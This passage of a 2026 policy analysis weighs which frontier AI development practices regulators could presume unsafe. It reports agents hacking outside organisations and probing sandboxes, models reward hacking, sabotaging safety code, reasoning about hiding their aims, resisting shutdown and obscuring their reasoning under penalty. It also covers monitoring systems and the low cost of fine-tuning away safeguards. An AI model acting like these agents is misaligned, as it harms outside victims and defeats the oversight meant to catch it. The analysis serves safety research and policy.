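OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also describes a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation, and a monitoring system that examines agents' actions and written reasoning. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

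On 23 October the company went further and ended internet access in frontier training. It said that neither training nor most evaluation needs it, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Models will learn from stored web pages and simulated versions of the internet instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, maintains that frontier training should have no live internet access. The company bases this on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it could change its position as they improve. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, The New Indian Express reports.

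AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation activity around 1 October. By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and revised how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

On 16 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. Their document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because, as ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI, NIST's testing body, was renamed for the same reason. The table follows the National Law Review's summary of the practices.

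| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need; allow only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway; assess risk before a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Define what each agent may do; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserving evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Keep model weights and records; shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
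| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Telling affected parties; 9. Telling the government; 10. Telling the public | Share timelines with victims; report near-misses voluntarily |

The agencies also define an "SI control incident" as, roughly, a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits matters because AISI never told its agents not to target outsiders. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing something, the agencies treat that action as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident in itself.

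OpenAI allows no live internet access in frontier training, while the agencies would allow access to approved addresses. AISI will now require its staff to "actively" justify internet access. This is very close to a presumption of unsafety, except that AISI applies it to itself and judges the justification.

### How strong is the case for listing live access?

Developers and testers lose some realism without a live connection, because a stored copy of the web does not respond to input as a live website does. A test on a stored copy could therefore understate what a criminal could achieve with the same model. But OpenAI's statement makes it hard for another large developer to claim that frontier training requires live access, and AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

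A smaller company might have a better objection because, unlike OpenAI, it may not be able to afford extensive collections of stored pages or simulated websites. A regulator could reduce this problem by accepting, as part of a rebuttal, the agencies' cheaper arrangement of a short list of approved addresses behind a monitored gateway.

The UK evidence also comes from tests in which AISI had removed filters that the public versions of these models normally have, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. This is a good reason not to extend the entry to every product that browses the web, but a weak reason to leave training and testing off the list, since developers most often run models with reduced safeguards at those stages.

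An entry that covered only live connections would have missed the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had meant that sandbox to be closed. Weak isolation also belongs on the list, although it is harder to define and a developer may believe its sandbox is sound. In April AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. AISI has also published a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape their sandboxes, which a regulator could use as at least a starting point for asking developers to test isolation before they rely on it.

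There is a strong case for listing both live access and weak isolation for the most capable models. Outsiders have suffered break-ins, several organisations have had similar accidents, and the largest developer involved has already stopped the practice in training.

### Training on tasks that reward cheating

Much of an agent's training is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a scoring program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *environment* is the task together with its tools and grader. If the grader is flawed, the model can get a high score without doing the work, for instance by making a broken program appear to pass its tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

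One practice that could be listed is continuing a training run after discovering that some of its environments reward cheating. Engineers could stop to repair those environments or remove them, but they might carry on because the model is still improving at most tasks. The model may then learn to cheat at programming, which is annoying but probably not a matter for a safety regulator. More seriously, learning to cheat might also lead it to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming.

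MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They began with a model that had been trained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. They told it about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these cheats.

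As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to do much worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. When the researchers asked what its goals were, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they had it work on part of their own project's code that was meant to help detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. They had not trained it to do either of these things.

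After ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer that tested only the chat behaviour would have thought the training had fixed the misbehaviour.

Three remedies worked better. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was to make the safety training more varied, so that it included situations closer to agents' work. The third, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model no longer learning to associate cheating with being a bad actor.

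The experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and selected the vulnerable tasks. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) provides some independent support. Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of cheating at small, harmless tasks, such as writing poems to a scoring rule. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave some harmful answers on unrelated subjects and tried to avoid being shut down in test scenarios. The training used written examples instead of reinforcement learning, so the study does not replicate the experiment.

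Later evidence suggests that cheating is common, though there is less evidence on whether it spreads. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked, which connects the problem to a real break-in. But no public evidence shows that flawed training environments caused this behaviour. In its August statement, OpenAI listed reward hacking among the behaviours that will create "increasingly serious risk" as models gain abilities such as hacking. It says it is improving its graders and training models on its largest runs to exploit the graders' weaknesses less.

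If the presumption applies only when a developer knows that an environment rewards cheating, the developer has a reason not to check. Extending it to every flawed environment may cover nearly every large run, since large collections of tasks are likely to contain mistakes. AISI had far fewer tasks to check and still gave agents wrong instructions in a number of runs. The entry would have to cover any developer that failed to make reasonable checks, and perhaps allow a small amount of cheating that the developer was already working to remove.

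A flat ban would also be a mistake here, because inoculation prompting seems to prevent most of the wider damage even though the model still cheats. If the practice were only presumed unsafe, a developer could rebut the presumption by using inoculation prompting and providing tests of the model's behaviour both as an agent and in chat. There is enough evidence to list knowingly continuing a run without any remedy, but not enough to justify stopping a run over every discovered flaw.

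### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour, both by reading it and by using monitoring programs. If they also train a model by rewarding or penalising what it writes there, it may learn to produce acceptable-looking reasoning without behaving any better.

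OpenAI says it keeps a model's written reasoning away from the graders that score the model's work. When it released its o1 model in 2024, the company said it wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning without first training that reasoning to look compliant. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, reportedly includes the practice among its guidelines. Graders can still score the model's final answer and actions, so the developer can penalise the act of cheating.

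In the main experiment on this practice, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. This reduced the cheating somewhat at first. With more training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning revealed the intention less often. Nobody has publicly traced a real accident to this practice, but such an accident would be difficult to trace if the training teaches models to hide their intentions, as feared.

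The finding matters more than it did in 2025 because developers rely more on models' written reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring examines it, and the American agencies want developers to keep it as evidence after an incident. The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery". According to the National Law Review, this means that after an incident during training, developers should avoid fixes that make future misbehaviour harder to detect. A hurried penalty on incriminating reasoning could have that effect.

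The Chinese company DeepSeek has not kept to OpenAI's practice. Its 2025 paper on the R1 model describes rewarding the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because mixed languages made it hard to read. In a later stage, graders also checked the reasoning for harmful content. Readable reasoning helps users, and checking for harmful content helps keep dangerous instructions out of reasoning shown to the public. A regulator that lists training on a model's reasoning would need to decide whether a reward for clear language is as bad as a penalty for admitting to cheating, and there is little evidence on that.

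There is also doubt about how much the practice protects. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%, so the written reasoning was already an incomplete record. Sceptics can argue that a legal rule shouldn't protect something so unreliable. Supporters can reply that a monitor that catches some misbehaviour is still worth having, especially while nothing clearly better exists.

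OpenAI's leaders have moved towards rules that would bind all developers. In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, as described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would give priority to *monitorability*, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. They argue that without shared standards, a developer that puts safety first falls behind one that doesn't. OpenAI says its own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

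The argument applies well to written reasoning. If grading the reasoning makes a model look safer or more pleasant to customers, a company that refuses to do it is at a disadvantage. But OpenAI's proposal is also meant to accommodate different technical approaches, which suggests a rule that developers must show that monitors still work, however they trained the model. A company with DeepSeek's methods could satisfy that rule if it had the evidence. A ban on grading the reasoning would be simpler to state, but an outside inspector would have to look at the graders' inputs to enforce it, and the ban would exclude uses that may be harmless.

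*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), whose many authors include researchers from several leading developers, takes a more cautious position. It calls the ability to read a model's reasoning fragile and urges developers to measure it and consider it when they choose how to train, but it does not ask for a universal prohibition. That position still seems about right for the law. For now, a duty to notify would fit better than a full presumption, since the regulator would learn who grades reasoning and why, and the notifications would produce the comparisons that are now missing.

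### Large runs without a prior risk review

A developer preparing a large run can choose the tasks, tools, isolation and monitoring separately, without making anyone responsible for checking whether the combination is safe. It can also restart an interrupted run under the old assumptions, even though the model has become more capable since they were made.

AISI's July incident is the clearest example of the second problem. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If AISI had reviewed the risk at the start of the exercise, it might have noticed the change, but it might also have reached the same judgment again, since the agents' behaviour went further than it had expected.

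OpenAI has described a more deliberate approach. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of aligned behaviour. It restarted that run on 28 August. The unauthorised connection of 20 September happened about three weeks later, though not necessarily in the same run. The company's checks had evidently left at least one gap. In September OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and in its November statement it described safety reviews between the stages of development.

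The American agencies similarly recommend that an organisation carry out a structured risk assessment before it starts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. It should start or resume the work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. One assessment can cover several runs, which reduces paperwork. After an incident, the organisation should record its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

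AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices organisations use to manage risk, partly because risks now appear earlier, during development itself. Drawing on three years of testing models, AISI presents new technical practices and controls as the most urgent need. It hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it isn't trying to mandate requirements for developers and wants to work them out with industry. In its own work, the repairs it considered urgent after the July incident were tighter network controls, monitoring while a test runs, and test designs that assume a capable model may exceed its instructions.

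The gap that AISI describes is a reason to review each new run, because a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may not be for this year's. It is also a reason not to write today's technical practices into law, since a requirement to use a particular monitor would become outdated sooner than a requirement to review.

However, if "no risk review" is on the list, a developer can avoid the presumption by writing any review at all. If the regulator responds by specifying what an adequate review has to show, developers will need something like a rebuttal for every large training run, and the list will become a licensing system for those runs. Congress might want such a system, but it should create one explicitly rather than through the list.

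"Resuming" is also too broad to be practical. Long runs stop for many reasons, including broken hardware, and a new review after every interruption would waste time without making anyone safer. The entry would make more sense if it covered only restarts after a safety incident, a large gain in capability, or a change in the agents' access to tools and networks.

Leadership approval is also a weak safeguard when the same leaders are worried about falling behind competitors. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, a claim the company may well contest. Independent assessors could help, and ITPro reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four of them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. As described, the agreements give the assessors access to information but don't appear to let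 them stop the run.

Reviewing a large training run before it starts is sensible and probably costs little compared with the run itself. But the argument for listing the lack of a review as presumptively unsafe is mostly that reviews are good management, and requiring developers to conduct them would achieve that more directly.

### Ranking the four by evidence

Training or testing with live internet access and weak isolation comes first because it is the only one of the four practices with a record of observed harm. Agents broke into Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure. The AISI runs provide evidence of attempted harm, including how many runs went wrong and under what conditions. It remains uncertain how often any particular model would cause or attempt such harm, and which safeguards would have been enough.

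The second practice is training on tasks that reward cheating. The Anthropic study was a controlled experiment that used real training tasks, found large effects and tested remedies. Harm outside the laboratory is still an inference from that experiment.

The third practice is training on models' written reasoning. Baker and colleagues showed that penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make cheating harder to see, but the evidence doesn't establish how much grading is too much, or whether milder uses, such as a reward for readable language, have the same effect. Much of the case for listing this practice rests on the prediction that people will need to read models' reasoning more as the models become more capable.

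Starting a run without a prior review comes last because nobody has compared reviewed runs with unreviewed ones. AISI candidly reported one case in which its judgment about internet access was outdated, and OpenAI's September incident shows that a developer can check carefully and still miss something.

A regulator does not have to act in this order. It could require a review immediately and at little cost, while a good entry on cheating needs a workable test of what the developer knew. If the regulator could adopt only one presumption in its first year, the accidents of 2026 are a clear reason to choose the one on agents that can reach other people's computers.

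## Internal use, automated research and release practices that could be listed

After training a model, a developer can deploy it inside the company, use it to build the next model, store its weights or publish them. Most publicly reported accidents happened during training and testing, so the case for listing these later practices depends more on experiments and on how much harm one mistake could do.

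### Internal use before testing or without monitoring

A company can use a new model long before its customers do. The model might write software or search the company's files while the safety team is still planning its tests. A list could include giving a model real work before anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities, and giving it real work without monitoring what it does.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes three ways an advanced model could cause harm before release. People inside the company could misuse it, someone could steal it, or it could act harmfully on its own. Using the model for ordinary work increases this last risk, because an agent that repairs a company's software needs real passwords and code access rather than the imitations a test can use.

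The nearest accident on record is the Hugging Face breach, which shows that an unreleased model can hurt outsiders. It doesn't show how often this would happen in everyday use, because OpenAI had set those agents a hacking test, and an agent with an ordinary job, such as tidying a database, may behave quite differently.

OpenAI evidently thought the risk went beyond tests, since the pause it imposed afterwards also covered other work in its research clusters. Other frontier companies already have internal monitors, so they could probably do something similar. In July, AISI published early lessons from trying to defeat those monitors, and it still sees open problems.

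Bills in Congress would make developers report on internal use, though these reporting duties would not let officials stop it. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the think tank Institute for Progress. The act would require a developer to explain publicly how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model internally. The developer would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on models that never leave the company.

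An entry could let developers run an untested model in an isolated environment but bar them from giving it live passwords or a real task. Separating testing from work in this way would address the objection that nobody can test a model without running it.

Developers will also object to the extra computing that monitoring needs. Staff who use a model may notice faults that formal tests miss, so a rule against early use could delay the discovery of some problems. A developer may also produce many versions of a model, which makes it impractical to run a full set of tests on each one. To avoid this, a House of Commons committee wants reassessment only when a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

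Using a model internally without monitoring is a stronger candidate for the list than using it before testing. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, a monitor may still catch the harm early. Without one, a developer may learn of the harm only after the victim does, as OpenAI did in July. Use before testing also belongs on the list, but a developer should be able to rebut that presumption fairly easily if it limits what the model can access and monitors it closely.

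### Letting AI systems do AI research

*Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI system designs a better AI system, which in turn designs a better one, and so on. Companies already use AI for parts of this work, and much of that is harmless. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes one example that a sensible regulator would not presume unsafe. The builders of a dataset called FineWeb-Edu had a language model label documents by educational value, then trained a filter on the labels and used it to cut 1.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text) to 280 billion. Models trained on the result scored 12% higher on a general knowledge test.

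Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" more narrowly, to mean a learning loop that runs without continuing human correction and in which each round builds on the results of the previous one. They treat a fully self-improving system as a goal for future research.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure warrants some caution because Claude did this work under human supervision and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how much Claude's work speeds up the research.

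In November, AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to MPs. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes passages in which AISI says that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence of acceleration. AISI also calls it "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

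On this evidence, it is reasonable to think that no self-sustaining loop exists yet. By Anthropic's own count, Claude did not lead about three-quarters of the company's research in August. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a small trial in which he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. It did this from a single general request, and when he asked for improvements, it found some. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, which didn't surprise him given how little computing power was available. He concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, which doesn't establish that it can produce radically new ideas.

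### What could go wrong, and who would notice

If such a loop did take off, people might no longer be able to check what it produced. Conitzer describes three levels of outcome. In the first, AI becomes much stronger than it is now but still acts mainly through computers. In the second, it acts directly in the physical world, perhaps by running robot factories, and reasons in terms that people can follow. In the third, its reasoning is beyond human understanding, so nobody could give it useful feedback. He isn't sure that anyone has thought hard about which of these to expect.

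Some people in the industry expect recursive improvement to have less dramatic effects. Conitzer quotes an Anthropic post which argues that it would not by itself immediately change how industry, societies or markets work, because more intelligence cannot, for example, show what a drug does over decades of use. The post also encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology.

Requiring a person to approve each step may not help much. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple systems, and a researcher would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman system's arguments about its successor. An entry requiring only human approval would therefore be easy to satisfy and might change nothing. The review has to be good enough that it sometimes leads to a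 refusal.

It's also unclear how a developer could rebut the presumption. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. If specialists can't agree on what would make the practice acceptable, a presumption against it will act as a ban, at least for now.

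### The argument that a rival will do it anyway

A company might accept all of this and still say that it has to go ahead because its competitors will. Conitzer models this argument as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player that starts recursive self-improvement gains a benefit of 1, which the other player doesn't share. Each start also causes expected damage of *r* to both players. Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so each player suffers 2*r* if both start. The table gives the result for player A.

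| | The other player starts | The other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| A refrains | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does, so each does better by starting when *r* is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, and once *r* is above ½ that is worse than if neither had started. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ½ and 1. Both players gain from both starting if *r* is below ½, and a player that starts when *r* is above 1 makes itself worse off, whatever the other does.

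Conitzer then assumes the opposite, that recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Two attempts are then no more dangerous than one, so the damage is *r* whether one player starts or both do. Suppose *r* is 1.5. If the other player refrains, A should refrain too, because it would lose 0.5 by starting. If the other player starts, A loses 1.5 by refraining but only 0.5 by starting too. The players could therefore settle on both starting or both refraining, and everyone is better off if both refrain. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable, each of whom lights candles because the other does. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions.

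In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company gains by breaking a promise to refrain, so a legal rule needs enforcement. In the Stag Hunt, a company would prefer to refrain if it were confident that the others would too, so requiring companies to notify a regulator, with inspections to check the notices, might be enough. A presumption covering every developer in a country would work in both games among those developers, but not against developers abroad.

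The model leaves out people who are not players. A company that considers only its own losses will use a lower *r* than the public would, and may think a gamble is worthwhile when the public would not. So the law may be needed even where the true value of *r* is above 1.

### Thresholds for automated research

Fist and colleagues were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier AI. They think the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it's less clear how much this would speed up AI or create severe risks. They want the government to prepare for such risks but aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

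If pacing becomes necessary, the first step would be to specify the thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. When a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster. An advantage over a simple stop is that researchers and computers would still have useful work to do.

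They also set five criteria for any intervention:

- It should target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears.
- It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

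A presumption against all automated AI research would fail the first three, since it would cover ordinary work such as filtering training data. An entry limited to loops that run at frontier scale without meaningful human review would do much better. If no such loop exists yet, the entry would stop almost nothing that companies do today, so the sceptics' point is a reason to list the practice early, before any company's business depends on it.

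Developers have already accepted the general idea of a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' published policies, says that every policy in its original 2024 review used capability thresholds. It gives automated AI research as one example of the capabilities covered. Developers also seem able to bear short delays. Anthropic is holding back the next stage of work on its latest model for six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose a delay on all developers, which would last no more than about three months.

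The evidence of danger is mostly indirect, but the possible harm is large enough to support a full presumption against unreviewed loops. For the growing amount of research that AI leads under supervision, a duty to notify seems about right, partly because the notices would give the regulator figures that don't come from a company's own index.

### Publishing the weights of a highly capable model

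A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The developer can't recall those copies or make anyone install a fix. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can add a filter or shut down the service after something goes wrong.

People who have the weights can also remove most safeguards. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so a user can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little *fine-tuning* (further training on a chosen set of examples) can undo that.

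Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) later published as a conference paper, tested this on language models. The researchers filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then tried to teach the models that knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models performed just as well on other tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. That made the method more than ten times as effective as the best earlier ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025).

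Even a safeguard ten times better than its predecessors can be cheap to remove. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one fine-tuning run to remove such a safeguard costs about $50 in computing time. They note that this assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may not be true of some attackers.

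Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested protein models. These models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins.

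Filtering out viral proteins mainly affected performance on viral proteins. One test measured how well models ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect ranking. On viral proteins, the largest model trained on unfiltered data scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, but the gain was only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, increasing model size helped both kinds of model by almost exactly the same amount.

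The averages hide big differences between virus families, though. Most of the loss in the largest model came from Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV. The model lost almost nothing on Orthomyxoviridae, the family that includes influenza. A developer could truthfully report that filtering had reduced its model's ability with viruses even if the model scored about as well as before on the tests for influenza's family. A regulator that accepted filtering as evidence would need to see the results for each family.

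The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences and restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The models became slightly worse with other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain with viral ones. Recovery cost more for larger models, so filtering may be harder to undo at frontier scale, but the largest model tested had 3 billion parameters.

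A related technique concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part. The developer could then publish the reduced version and keep the full one for trusted users. A determined attacker might still be able to retrain the reduced version to restore that knowledge.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found some kind of safeguard on 95% of frontier language models but on only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models. Maiwald and colleagues write that developers typically release specialised biological models with open weights. Epoch AI counts only about 23% of the models in its data as having open weights, so the practice may be less common than they suggest. The protein models in the experiment are far too small for California's SB 53 to cover, so a list with the same threshold would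 not cover them either.

### Whether the benefits of openness outweigh this

O'Brien and colleagues credit open-weight models with greater transparency, open research and decentralised access. Researchers can inspect and modify such a model without asking its developer, and a university or small company can run it without depending on one supplier. Much of the research on safeguards also needs open weights, because outsiders can't fine-tune a model without them.

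A listing may also have limited effect. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If open-model developers are this close behind, stopping one of them may delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. Many of these developers are also beyond the reach of a listing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

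Withholding the weights may not always work either. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description. To the extent that they can, a developer that publishes a full paper about its model loses some of the protection it gets from withholding the weights.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software or prepare for a new kind of attack. The best reason to put the burden of persuasion on the developer is that a regulator can later allow a release it wrongly delayed but can't reverse one it wrongly permitted.

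The case for listing is strong only for models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. Publishing such a model amounts to offering it to everyone with every safeguard switched off, so the developer could first ask whether it would be willing to do that. For models that would be harmless without safeguards, a presumption would sacrifice the benefits of openness and gain little. Filtered training data should count in a developer's favour, but after the October results it shouldn't be enough by itself to rebut the presumption.

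### Keeping dangerous weights under weak security

If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer loses control of them just as it would by publishing them, but honest researchers gain nothing. Epoch AI found that frontier language models rely heavily on filters that run while the model is in use. A thief can run the stolen weights without those filters and fine-tune away most of the remaining safeguards. Better safeguards on a company's public model may make its weights more valuable to people who want a version without them.

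Frontier companies seem to agree that security should increase with capability. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that recent models have crossed new thresholds for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This triggered stronger security under the developers' own frameworks. SB 53 leaves the level of protection largely to the developer.

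A regulator could list keeping a model that has crossed such a threshold under security too weak for that threshold. The route to harm is clear, and unlike open release or early internal use, weak security has no benefit beyond saving money and effort. But the argument is based on what a thief could do with the weights rather than on a record of thefts and their consequences.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as weak security. A detailed public standard could quickly go out of date and might help attackers plan. A presumption avoids part of this problem, because the developer could submit confidential results from outside specialists it had paid to try to steal the weights. If a good standard emerges, a duty to meet it would be simpler than a listing.

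The regulator should probably act on security before it acts on publication, because an entry that stops a company from publishing a dangerous model does little good if somebody can steal the model from the company's servers.

### What the Commons committee recommended

In a report published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI, which isn't a regulator, depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies therefore don't have to give AISI access to a model before release, or act when its assessment differs from theirs. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. It identified ten gaps, and the table gives its response to four of them, as the Society for Computers & Law describes it.

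| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment | Safeguards that apply during development; a power to pause high-risk training and testing |
| No independent check on safety claims | Evidence from developers of designated high-risk systems; meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| No power to stop unsafe systems | Powers to delay or prohibit deployment, and to suspend services whose risks nobody can control |
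| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Stronger safeguards; international cooperation on high-risk releases |

This comes close to a presumption in that the developer of a designated system would have to support its claims with evidence. But it would apply to systems that ministers or the regulator designate, rather than to listed practices. Training would also continue until the regulator used its power to pause it, whereas under a presumption the company would automatically have to wait.

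The committee also favours a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would serve as the general duty behind a list. It wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI, and the regulator to enforce their decision. Companies and the public should know who sets the limits, on what evidence and how to challenge them. A list with published reasons for each entry would fit this approach well.

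A British list would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator might suspend such a firm's UK service, but it would find it much harder to pause training in California and could not recall weights that a Chinese company had published.

The government appears not to have replied formally to the report by early December. In September, before the report came out, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he made no specific commitments.

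Burnham went further on 30 November, telling another committee that AI that improves itself without human direction would be a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree to. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. These overlap with several of the gaps the committee identified, but they don't include a new regulator or a legal power to pause training.

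He hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign an agreement on these lines at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. The United States is a member, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV.

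## Writing an entry that can be applied

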